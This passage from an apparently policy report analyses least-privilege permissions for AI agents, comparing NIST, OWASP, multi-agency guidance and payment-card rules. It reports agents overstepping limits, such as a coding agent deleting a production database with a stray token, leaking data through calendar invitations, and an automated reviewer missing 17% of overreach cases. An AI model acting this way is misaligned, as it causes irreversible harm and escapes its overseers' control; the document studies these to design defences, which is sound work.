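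Prompts can also turn one hurried decision into a lasting permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people checked an agent depended on time pressure and trust as well as the action's risk. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

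Asking users to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three methods in a study of 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, users' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

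Sandboxing looks more promising because it changes which actions need the user's approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced limits on file and network access within which Claude Code can work freely. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The company gives no sample size, and its engineers may be unusually good at configuring a sandbox. But the result suggests that developers don't always have to choose between tighter limits and fewer interruptions.

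Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, uses a model to review actions that could do harm and block those it considers dangerous or unauthorised. While it is on, the software sets aside the user's broadest permission rules so that the commands they cover are reviewed too. This is probably better than a tired person clicking "approve", but it is still a behavioural control. The underlying account keeps all its access, so any harmful action the model misses has its full effect. In a test that Anthropic reported in March, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

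Human approval is a reasonable way to handle an occasional action that is both necessary and dangerous. It doesn't justify leaving unnecessary permissions in place, especially since each one may add more prompts and make people pay less attention to all of them.

### What happened with Android apps and cloud accounts

Smartphone apps had a similar problem, even though they were much easier to analyse. Felt, Chin and colleagues tested 940 Android apps for *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011) and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need. Many of the developers seemed to be trying to follow least privilege but were confused by poor documentation. Users didn't reliably catch the unneeded permissions either. Salerno and colleagues cite studies that found users paid limited attention to Android's permission requests and had a limited understanding of them.

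Android originally asked for all of an app's permissions at installation. In 2015 it began asking for sensitive ones when an app first needed them, which gave users a better idea of what the access was for. In 2020 it began taking permissions back from apps that people had stopped using, without requiring users to do anything.

Agents could copy some of this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* suggests that add-on skills declare the permissions they need, and that software enforce those limits on every tool call. But a phone user only has to decide whether a map app can use their location, while a coding agent's user may have to judge unfamiliar commands that the agent has just chosen, many times an hour.

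Cloud accounts are a closer comparison because they also give software long-lasting access to company systems. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report which found that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Companies may keep some unused permissions for emergencies, but emergencies can't plausibly explain the other 99%. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 2022 study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. The most likely cause of a rate that high is a broad default that almost nobody changed.

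Cloud companies have responded by automating some of the work. Amazon, for example, offers a tool that finds unused access, but an administrator still has to act on the findings. A better default can help people who never look at their settings. GitHub took a step in this direction when it let agentic workflows run on its built-in token, as described earlier, because the easiest option now also grants fairly narrow access.

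## What current standards require and what they only recommend

Loosening an agent's limits saves time immediately, while the harm may come later and fall on someone else. A standard could give companies a reason to keep permissions narrow anyway. Its effect depends on how firmly the rule is worded, whether companies have to follow it, and whether anyone checks that they do.

### "Must", "should" and "may"

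*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words for obligations used in RFCs, the documents in which internet engineers publish their standards. "Must", "shall" and "required" mark an absolute requirement. "Should" and "recommended" mean that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but that people have to understand and weigh the full implications first. "May" and "optional" let each supplier choose whether to include an item.

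If a standard stated that an agent "must" hold only the permissions its task needs, a company that ran its invoice agent under the clerk's full login would not conform. If the standard used "should" instead, the same company might conform, but only if it had a good reason for the broad login and had considered what a misled agent could do with it. A company that never considered the question would not meet even the recommendation, so a "should" is not optional under these definitions.

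In practice, a company can avoid a "should" much more easily than a "must". An auditor can test whether the agent's account can release a payment, but can't easily test whether somebody weighed the consequences of ignoring a recommendation a year ago. Unless the company had to write down its reasons at the time, it can come up with them when the auditor asks.

Bradner advises authors to use "must" sparingly, where systems need it to work together or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. He warns against using it to impose a method that systems don't need to work together. By that test, an author could justify a "must" for narrow permissions, since broad ones have already caused harm, but would find it harder to justify one for a particular policy language or brand of credential broker.

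These definitions apply only in documents that adopt them, usually with a set sentence near the beginning. In ordinary government guidance, "should" may mean anything from a firm instruction to a suggestion.

A "must" also binds only companies that claim to conform to the standard. Bradner calls it a requirement "of the specification", meaning a condition for making that claim. Other companies can ignore it unless a law, a contract (which is how payment-card rules bind shops) or their own policy requires them to follow the standard.

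### AC-6, a general rule that already covers agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers least privilege in control AC-6 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control instructs organisations to give people, and "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for the tasks the organisation has assigned, according to the copy of the text in *Least Privilege* on STIG Viewer, a third-party website.

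NIST wrote AC-6, its least-privilege control, with ordinary software in mind, but the control also covers processes acting on behalf of users, which describes an agent handling a clerk's invoices well. The tools the agent calls run as processes, and they act on the clerk's behalf. A company that applies AC-6 to its finance system therefore can't exempt the agent merely because the control never mentions AI.

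NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so not every system has to meet it.

Leaving least privilege out of the low baseline makes sense for a system that neither holds nor can reach anything valuable. But an agent's authority can extend well beyond the system where it works. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database was doing a routine job in a test environment, which an assessor might easily have rated as low-impact. The assessor would have had to know about the token in an unrelated file to see how much was at stake.

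Separate federal rules require US federal agencies to apply the catalogue, though agencies can tailor a baseline to a particular system. Other organisations, including private companies, can choose whether to adopt it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-6 Least Privilege* makes the owner of each information resource, or someone the owner designates, responsible for implementing the control. Staff there have to comply because the university's policy requires it.

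AC-6 is also vague about what counts as one task. An assessor could reasonably accept a single permanent grant for all three jobs the clerk gives her agent, because each of the seven operations it permits is necessary for something the company has assigned. But that grant includes the dangerous combination described earlier, since it lets the agent read outside mail, read private bank statements and send those statements out.

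A stricter assessor could use the same control to object. In its discussion of AC-6, NIST tells organisations to consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts where they need them to achieve least privilege. The company could run three agents, each under its own account, so that no agent could perform all seven operations. AC-6 supports this arrangement but doesn't clearly require it.

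### What six government agencies recommend for agents

The most direct official advice on agents' permissions is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026. The directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

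The agencies write that "strict adherence to the principle of least privilege is critical", and illustrate the danger with an agent that handles purchasing. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it is first deployed. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because they record every action under the agent's own identity.

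The advice that follows is more specific than AC-6. Among other things, the agencies would have organisations:

- limit each agent's tools to an approved list of tools and versions
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them
- check identity and authorisation on every request, at a central decision point
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges

The advice about checking every request addresses another of their scenarios, in which a support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions. When an attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions without the fresh check they should have needed. The same risk led Saltzer and Schroeder to distrust remembered permission checks in 1975.

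All of these controls appear under the heading "Recommended best practices". Some begin with the word "require", as in "Require just-in-time credentials", but the heading means the agencies are recommending that organisations impose these rules on their agents. An organisation can still decide whether to adopt a rule, which would then be a hard limit on its agents.

Two passages come closer to a requirement. An appendix lists least privilege among the "prerequisites before implementation of AI agents", along with exact limits on resources, operations and timeframes. Under it, organisations would also narrow privileges for each sub-task and revoke the higher ones as soon as the work is finished. A prerequisite is normally mandatory, but the agencies introduce the appendix in the main text as a list of prerequisites "to consider".

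The other passage is in the conclusion, where the agencies call some safeguards "not optional". They name strong governance, explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight, but not least privilege. They probably don't consider least privilege less important, since they had already called it critical and good governance would normally include control over access. Still, that sentence isn't proof that the agencies made least privilege mandatory.

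The agencies go further than least privilege by saying organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under least privilege, an agent gets whatever permissions its task needs, however dangerous the task, whereas this advice would rule out some tasks altogether. The invoice agent might be ruled out even with its four narrow permissions, because it drafts payments and reads supplier records.

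It is unclear how literally the agencies mean their advice to restrict agents to low-risk work. They also give detailed advice on getting a person's approval before an agent deletes critical records or resets a system, and an agent restricted to low-risk work would never do either. Perhaps they expect many organisations to use agents for riskier work anyway and want those organisations to have some protection.

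The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is voluntary and has no test that an organisation can pass or fail. It recommends regular reviews by third parties, and a disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. It also gives reasons why firmer rules might be premature. Relevant standards are immature, and methods for evaluating agents can give different results after small changes in wording, which makes an agent's security very hard to validate. This difficulty is a strong reason not to require that an agent always behave well, but a weaker reason not to require limits on its permissions, because a company can test whether its finance system refuses a payment request without predicting what the model will do.

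### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has two projects that could explain how AC-6 should work for agents. As of their latest documents, neither had produced a rule on agent permissions.

The first belongs to its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February 2026, describes a possible demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The public could comment on the draft until 2 April.

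On permissions, Booth and colleagues ask how least privilege can work for an agent if nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will need to do. They also ask whether the rules could change automatically when an agent gains new tools, and how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources. A user may have the right to see each source but not the combined answer.

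This paper takes least privilege as given and raises the question of how to apply it, so it would be unfair to cite it as evidence that NIST considers the principle optional. One technology it lists, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, objects and policies as a graph and can update its rules in response to events. The paper describes this technology as suitable for agents, partly because it supports delegation and least privilege.

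Even if the project succeeds, it would produce a practice guide with example systems and lessons learned, not a binding rule. It would first cover agents used inside organisations, such as assistants for office work, security analysis and software development, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources until later.

According to Booth and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth as its main authorisation method and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. This gives developers a standard way to issue and present tokens, but a valid token can still grant far more access than the task needs, as with ChatGPT's Gmail connector. Many live servers, as described earlier, don't require authentication at all.

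NIST's second project would adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue through overlays, which select controls from it and explain how to apply them to a particular kind of system. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Until 20 October 2026 the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it because an executive order of 29 September told government departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order left earlier publications unchanged, and the overlays still cover ordinary AI systems.

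The project proposes five overlays. One covers agents working alone, and another covers several agents working together. The other three cover language-model assistants, predictive AI (such as systems that estimate whether a borrower will repay) and the developers who build AI. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. As of 2 December 2026, no other overlay had a draft outline on the project's page. Such an outline comes before the first full public draft, so the agent overlays were probably not close to being finished.

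AC-6 does not specify whether "necessary" means necessary for everything an agent might do or only for its current task. An agent overlay could settle this. Until one does, AC-6 still applies to agents in any organisation that has adopted it, but each organisation has to decide for itself what it requires.

### OWASP's risk lists and the Agent Control Standard

OWASP has published both advice on agents and a specification that sets requirements. In December 2025 it released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which introduced "least agency". OWASP (2025) ranks misuse of tools second and "Identity & Privilege Abuse" third. The third category covers cases where leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope.

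OWASP (2025) describes its Top 10 as guidance, a list of risks and mitigations. It ranks risks but doesn't give a company anything to conform to, as a standard would. In an endorsement published with the list, a NIST specialist in attacks on AI said that it "sets a new standard", but in context this is praise for its quality. More than 100 people from security research and industry contributed, so the list is good evidence of what specialists worry about.

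OWASP updated its separate list of risks for applications built on language models in September 2026, and says the new edition drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion (OWASP, 2026). Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, says in the same announcement that excessive agency now ranks third and is the risk on which the experts and the incident records agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection against this risk. If he is right, the case for narrow permissions has become stronger, but they are still only a recommendation in the list.

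In the same announcement, OWASP said it had received the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* as a donation. The standard describes a common way for agent platforms to expose hooks, which are points where outside software can enforce a policy. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate specification with the same initials that also deals with enforcing policies while an agent runs.

A draft of the *Agent Control Standard* from May 2026, before the donation, contains detailed conformance rules for version 0.1.0. They use "must", "should" and "may" in capitals, as Bradner's definitions do. A conforming system must implement a baseline called ACS-Core, under which a tool call goes roughly like this:

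1. The agent's platform sends the proposed call to a separate program, called the Guardian, before running it.
2. The Guardian answers with one of five decisions, which are to allow the call, deny it, modify it, ask about it or defer it.
3. If the call goes ahead, the platform reports the result to the Guardian.
4. The platform adds each step to a record in which every entry depends on the ones before it, so later tampering shows.

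This is the firmest language in any of these documents, and the Guardian resembles the check outside the model described earlier. But while the conformance rules require a place to enforce limits, they leave the choice of limits to the company. The invoice company could install a Guardian that allowed every operation in the clerk's login and still conform to those rules.

They also seem to leave open what kind of program the Guardian is. Pillar Security, which contributed to the standard, compares it in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* with an existing standard for monitoring software. Suppliers share an interface but decide for themselves what to build behind it. A Guardian that applies fixed rules would be a structural control, while one that consults a second language model would be a behavioural one.

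The baseline leaves out some features that would help with least privilege. One optional profile requires the platform to give the Guardian an inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources at the start of each session. An extension to that profile requires an update whenever the inventory changes. A company that claims only the baseline doesn't have to do either, so its agent could gain an email tool halfway through a session without the Guardian receiving an updated inventory. Another profile labels data with its origin, which a system like CaMeL needs in order to control where information can go.

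The same provision can be a recommendation for some users and a requirement for others. In the baseline, platforms "should" include a cryptographic fingerprint of each request's contents in the record of each step. Without it, the record protects information about the steps but not the exact contents of the agent's requests. A stricter profile for auditing makes the fingerprint a "must". A company can choose which profiles to claim, and its software declares them at the start of a session. A Guardian may refuse a session if the platform lacks a profile that the Guardian's policy requires, but this is a check between two programs, not an inspection by an outside auditor.

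### Whether "optional" is the right word

The table compares the documents' treatment of agents' permissions.

| Document | Words on permissions | Force | Who has to follow it | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, in NIST's SP 800-53 | Access that is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks" | Instruction, in the moderate and high baselines | US federal agencies, and organisations that adopt it or agree to it | Assessment of the organisation's controls |
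| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by six agencies | "Limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required for its task" | Recommended best practice | Nobody | No set test |
| Concept paper, Booth and colleagues | "How do we establish 'least privilege' for an agent" | Question in a draft | Nobody | Nothing to check |
| COSIS overlays for agents, NIST | No draft outline as of 2 December 2026 | In preparation | Nobody yet | Nothing to check yet |
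| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP | "Identity & Privilege Abuse", listed as a risk | Guidance | Nobody | Companies review their own systems |
| *Agent Control Standard*, draft of version 0.1.0 | A deployment "MUST implement ACS-Core", with no rule on how narrow permissions must be | Requirement to have the checks | Anyone who claims to conform | Software declares its profiles when a session starts |

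For a US federal system under the moderate or high baseline, the agency must start from AC-6, the least privilege control, which covers an agent that acts for its users. A system under the low baseline has no such rule unless the agency adds it. Least privilege is optional for a private company that hasn't adopted the catalogue or accepted it in a contract.

The six agencies' guidance is voluntary, but they consider strict adherence critical and give no examples of when an organisation might reasonably do without it. In Bradner's terms, their advice is much closer to a strong "should" than to a "may". OWASP's Top 10 is also voluntary, but a company that has read it and still gives its agent an administrator's login can hardly claim that it didn't know about the risk.

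Of these documents, the draft *Agent Control Standard* most clearly leaves limits on an agent's access optional. A company that chooses to conform can meet every requirement in the baseline and still decide for itself how much access its agent has. The concept paper and the agent overlays are at too early a stage to classify this way.

Other documents may impose firmer duties on a particular company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point readers to a European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard titled "Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems", now numbered EN 304 223. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems and, as law, isn't voluntary. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard also have their own provisions. The documents in the table therefore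 can't establish that standards in general treat least privilege as optional, since that claim would have to hold for these documents too.

If no law, contract or internal policy applied, the invoice company could run its agent under the clerk's full login without breaching anything in the table. But it would be ignoring advice that six government agencies consider critical.

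## Whether least privilege should be a requirement

In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, noting that some organisations already apply least privilege to their agents (NIST, 2026). More than 930 organisations and individuals had responded by the March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and found that commenters most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs.

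Some commenters wanted the US government to make its suppliers meet minimum rules on what agents can do, while the main trade groups wanted voluntary guidance. NIST isn't a regulator, and it said it would use the responses for "voluntary guidelines and best practices" (NIST, 2026). A law, a contract or the government's purchasing rules would therefore have to make any requirement binding.

The argument for a requirement has five premises:

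1. Nobody can rule out the compromise of an agent.
2. An agent's authority limits the loss from a compromise.
3. Companies can narrow that authority at an acceptable cost.
4. Companies won't narrow it enough voluntarily, partly because other people bear some of the harm.
5. A standard can state the rule in a way that lets an auditor test whether a company follows it.

A company could accept the premises about compromise, loss and cost, and conclude only that least privilege is a good idea. The case for requiring it depends on the premises about voluntary adoption and testing, and on whether a requirement would work better than the alternatives.

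### Nobody can rule out compromise

Models are getting much harder to mislead, which is the best reason to doubt this premise. In the test Anthropic commissioned, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. But Anthropic (2026) writes in its response to NIST that "no model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs". It also points out that most attackers can currently make more money from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents. A company whose agent has gone a year without an incident therefore can't conclude that the agent would withstand a determined attack.

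It is also hard to verify that a flaw in a model has been fixed. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the faulty line, change it and test the result. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, explain that a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, so even after retraining, developers struggle to confirm that the fix works in other situations.

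Ordinary error matters too. Wallsten and Oh Lam mention a filing in which Princeton researchers argue that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.9%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still get an average of one wrong a day.

This premise is well supported. Perfect resistance may be possible one day, but nobody can currently show that a particular agent has it.

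### Authority limits the loss

This premise is true almost by definition, because an agent's authority includes everything it can bring about. In practice, however, a company writes down permissions, and an agent may be able to do more with them than the company expects. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that passes on a message by putting it in the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent has no access to the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read.

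Narrow permissions are therefore much better at preventing a specific operation, such as releasing a payment, than at keeping a fact secret. For specific operations, the OpenSSH evidence and some of the incidents described earlier support the premise that limiting permissions contains damage.

### Narrow access at an acceptable cost

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, considers permission scoping a mature technique that companies have failed to apply. Its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) calls the technique "severely underimplemented" in current agents. The tests described earlier suggest that scoping permissions can require little extra computing, although nobody has properly measured the staff time it takes.

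Anthropic objects that the burden of least privilege depends on the agent, because a general-purpose agent needs broad access by design. A burdensome rule could make security worse if it leads people to turn off protections. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* argues strongly for least privilege but concedes that people tend to disable controls that get in their way. The developer frustrated by Claude Code's prompts largely did so.

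The company that owns a general agent can still set an outer limit on its permissions and let the agent get temporary permissions within that limit. So it is reasonable to think companies can easily remove some of a general agent's access, which is a weaker form of the premise. The full premise is well supported for agents like the invoice agent, which do the same few jobs every day.

### Whether companies will do it voluntarily

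The counts given earlier show that many agents have more access than they need. Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of 89 sources. They found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to someone's instructions, keep those actions within what that person had delegated, and contest them afterwards. Companies that do this well may not publish the details, so the review is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

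Anthropic argues that market incentives are "broadly aligned" with better security. Large companies and regulated industries want guarantees before they let agents do sensitive work, so suppliers have a reason to provide them. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) give this some support in NIST's official *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, which reports wide agreement that security worries are holding back adoption. If buyers refuse to use insecure agents, suppliers may make them more secure without a rule requiring it.

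But in the same response, Anthropic says that incentives reward the makers of agent tools for "shipping fast and connecting broadly", and that one result is configurations that grant far more access than a task requires. Both descriptions may be accurate. A large bank can inspect a product and refuse to buy it, but a company the size of PocketOS has much less influence over the tokens its hosting provider offers.

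Buyers also demand protection mainly for themselves. The people who arrived to collect rental cars had no say in what PocketOS's agent could reach. Suppose that narrowing an agent's access costs c a year and reduces expected losses by L, and that the company bears a share s of those losses. A company that considers only its own money will narrow the access if c is less than s × L. But narrowing is worthwhile for everyone together if c is less than L. The company therefore does too little whenever

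s × L < c < L

For example, suppose a support agent can read every customer's records. Restricting it to one customer's records at a time would cost the company $8,000 a year and reduce expected losses by $20,000 a year. The company bears a quarter of those losses and its customers bear the rest, so the restriction would save the company only $5,000. The company leaves the access as it is, and its customers still bear $15,000 a year in expected losses that the restriction would have prevented. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured what share of the losses companies bear for real agents.

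The formula also shows that the argument for requiring least privilege is much weaker for some permissions than for others. If the invoice agent pays a thief, most of the loss falls on the company that chose its permissions, so s is close to 1. The company may still choose badly, but outsiders have less reason to overrule it. They have more reason to restrict access to supplier records, because suppliers are harmed if their bank details leak.

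The shortfall might also be temporary. Anthropic compares agents with earlier technologies, noting that people took years to learn not to put card numbers in emails. Companies may learn to narrow agents' access in the same way. But Hayum and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warn that adoption may advance "unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction". Much of the harm from such a breach could fall on people outside those companies.

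There is good evidence that voluntary adoption has fallen short so far. The market may not correct this soon enough, particularly when outsiders bear the harm, but nobody has shown how large a problem would remain.

### A clause that an auditor could test

TechNet, a technology trade group, told NIST that premature mandates could lock companies into security methods before it is clear which work best. It prefers standards that set a required result, as aviation regulators do, and leave the design to the company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) also draws the comparison to aviation, and wants the government to define the safety outcomes it requires without dictating how companies build agents.

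A least-privilege rule can satisfy much of this objection, because it can require certain operations to fail without specifying the software that blocks them. For the invoice agent, a clause might read:

1. The agent must use its own account, which no person or other agent shares.
2. Every system that the account can reach must refuse any operation that is not on the agent's permission list.
3. For each permission, the list must give the task that needs it, the limits on its use and the person who approved it.
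4. Each credential must expire within an hour, and each permission must end after 90 days unless the approver renews it.
5. Before deployment, and after any change to the model, tools or permissions, the company must attempt operations outside the list from the agent's account and record that they failed.

Several commenters support parts of this. Two industry coalitions want people to be able to delegate specific tasks without exposing their main credentials, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Mallah wants permissions to start from nothing and expire unless someone renews them. In *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recommend repeating security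 tests after significant changes to an agent's model or configuration.

An auditor could check the invoice agent in an afternoon. The auditor would use the agent's account in a test copy of the finance system to try to release a $1 payment, change a supplier's bank details and draft a payment of $5,000. All three attempts should fail, while a draft of $4,999 to an account on file should succeed. The auditor would test a cap of 20 drafts a morning by submitting a twenty-first. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions to be one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

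### How a company could comply on paper

The company could meet all five parts of this clause and still give the agent everything in the clerk's login.

| Part of the clause | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Separate account | Creates an account called "invoice-agent" and copies the clerk's 14 operations to it |
| Refusal of anything off the list | Puts all 14 operations on the list |
| Reason for each permission | Writes "accounts payable support" beside every one |
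| Expiry | Has a script replace the credentials every hour, while a manager renews all 14 permissions with one click every 90 days |
| Test that other operations fail | Tries to open the payroll system, which the clerk's login never covered |

The agent can still release a $90,000 payment. The company has given vague reasons for the agent's permissions, but it hasn't falsified a test or hidden a permission. The long list of permissions makes the clause easier to meet because the systems have fewer operations to refuse.

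To catch this, an auditor has to test whether the agent needs each permission. One method is to remove a permission in the test system and rerun the agent on a sample of last month's invoices. If the agent still does the work, the company must remove that permission. The auditor should start with the most powerful permissions and leave off any that prove unnecessary while testing the rest, because the agent may have two tools that do the same job. Checking 14 operations with five runs each, to allow for the model's variability, takes 70 runs.

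The company can defeat this test too, by defining the task broadly. If it says the agent's job is to "run accounts payable" and includes one urgent payment in the sample, the agent needs permission to release payments. An auditor can object that a person should handle urgent payments, but that is a disagreement about how to run the business, which the test can't settle.

A standard could avoid disagreement over what an agent needs by forbidding particular combinations of permissions. For example, it could bar any agent that reads mail from outside the company from releasing payments or changing bank details. An auditor can check this without judging the agent's needs. But a rule that specific will be wrong for some companies, and if the standard allows exceptions for good reasons, companies will argue that they qualify.

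Companies would also have an incentive to audit themselves leniently. Mallah thinks self-assessment is insufficient and wants people with no commercial interest in the agent to identify its risks. Outside review would make it harder for companies to comply only on paper, but outside auditors cost money and may still accept the company's definition of the task.

The premise about testing is therefore well supported for part of the rule. An auditor can reliably check that an agent has its own account, that its limits hold and that its permissions expire. It is much harder to check that the agent has only the permissions it needs, because that depends on how the company defines the work.

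### The precedent in payment-card security

Companies that handle payment cards already have to follow a similar rule, Requirement 7 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It combines least privilege with "need to know", defined as access to the least data needed for a job, according to a third-party copy of the text, WithPCI's *Restrict Access to System Components and Cardholder Data by Business Need-to-Know*. The rules cover employees, contractors and suppliers, and some also cover accounts used by software. An agent that handles card data through such an account would presumably have to comply.

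Under Requirement 7, a company must define access based on each person's job and the least privileges that job requires (WithPCI reproduces this rule), and assign access accordingly. An access control system must also cover every system component and enforce the permissions assigned to people and software.

The rule on software accounts is the closest to what an agent standard would need. According to WithPCI, an account may have only the privileges the application needs to operate. This was a best practice until 31 March 2025 and has been a requirement since. A standard for agents could also begin as a recommendation and announce at the outset when it will become binding, so that suppliers have time to offer narrower permissions.

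PCI DSS also partly addresses the complaint that requirements lock companies into particular methods. Each of these rules comes with an objective, and under the standard's "customized approach" a company can show that it meets the objective in another way.

Assessors read the company's policies, examine access settings and supplier documentation, and interview the managers responsible. Microsoft reproduces another rule, which requires the policies to be written down, up to date, in use and known to the people they affect. These checks could catch a company that has no access policy or ignores the one it has. But a company with a broad policy and matching settings could pass many of them, just as the invoice company could pass the draft clause. "Necessary for the application to operate" is an especially loose standard for an agent that does many jobs. Some merchants also assess themselves,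 using a questionnaire from the PCI Security Standards Council that includes Requirement 7.

PCI DSS is good evidence that an industry can write a least-privilege requirement and assess companies against it, but it doesn't show whether the requirement made companies narrow anyone's access or reduced thefts of card data. To find out, a researcher could compare access settings before and after the rule took effect, or losses at similar companies with and without it. Total card fraud is a poor measure because chip cards and better fraud detection arrived over the same period. The rule on software accounts has also been binding for less than two years, so there has been little time to observe its effects.

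### Guidance alone

Cybersecurity Dive reports that two bank trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, asked NIST for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance with practical examples. *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information* (2026), from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. It also quotes a warning against a rigid framework that forces new inventions into "ill-fitting categories".

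Guidance is cheap and easy to revise, and it helps companies that don't know how to restrict an agent. It does little to change the behavior of a company that understands the risk but leaves its customers to bear it. The company in the support agent example would still save money by ignoring the guidance after reading it.

Guidance may also become harder to ignore over time. Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute expect courts to use a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it. If they are right, guidance and a requirement differ less than the trade groups suggest, but judges and insurers would have to decide how much the guidance requires.

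Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that any standard, voluntary or not, can favour companies whose products already match it. They report that ACT, a trade group for app developers, fears that guidance written for very large companies will shut out small ones. A requirement would make that problem worse if it specified a particular product design or paperwork that only a large company could afford.

### Liability for harm

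Mallah argues that clear legal liability would do the most to make companies adopt good security, and thinks existing law on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud may already provide much of it. Liability has an advantage over a detailed rule because the company can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm and nobody has to define its agent's task.

Liability raises s in the earlier formula. Suppose half of the support agent's victims can prove who leaked their records and recover their losses. The company's share of the $20,000 then rises from $5,000 to $12,500, so it will spend $8,000 to narrow the access. If only one victim in ten can prove it, the share is $6,500 and the company still leaves the access as it is.

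Victims may often struggle to prove who caused their loss, because someone whose data turns up in a fraud may never learn which company's agent leaked it. Mallah's proposal for mandatory incident reports would help. A small company may also be unable to pay for a large loss. An Ohio bill that Mallah supports would stop companies from using an underfunded subsidiary to avoid liability, but it wouldn't help when the company itself lacks the money. Payment after the event is also a poor remedy for irreversible harm, such as the publication of medical records.

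### Secure defaults from suppliers

A rule could instead require the companies that make tools and platforms to offer narrow permissions and switch them on by default. One change by a supplier would reach all its customers, including those who never read guidance. Customers could also no longer excuse broad access by saying that nothing narrower is available. An auditor could easily test compliance by creating a token with the default settings and listing what it allows.

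Anthropic suggests a voluntary version, in which NIST would define "secure-by-default" for tool developers. CCIA wants the government to use its buying power to promote products that are secure by design. Both ideas would leave most of the work to the companies that know the tools best.

But the supplier doesn't know the customer's task. A mail service can issue a read-only token, but it can't know that an agent should read only the vendor invoices folder. Customers can also override a default, as happened in the workflow in Levi's GitHub demonstration. Secure defaults would probably fix much of the over-privilege that results from inattention, but much less of the over-privilege that companies choose deliberately.

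### Requirements only for high-consequence actions

Siskind and colleagues propose starting with unacceptable outcomes, tracing how an agent could cause them, and designing systems to prevent it from doing so. They argue that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. They don't give a count to support "most", but the approach makes sense without one. They want NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for agents' authority, with compliance a condition of selling to the federal government.

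For the invoice agent, one unacceptable outcome is money reaching an account nobody has checked. The agent could cause this by releasing payments, adding suppliers or changing bank details. A rule covering these three operations would prevent most of the worst losses without requiring anyone to justify access to purchase orders. It would also cost small companies less than a rule covering every permission.

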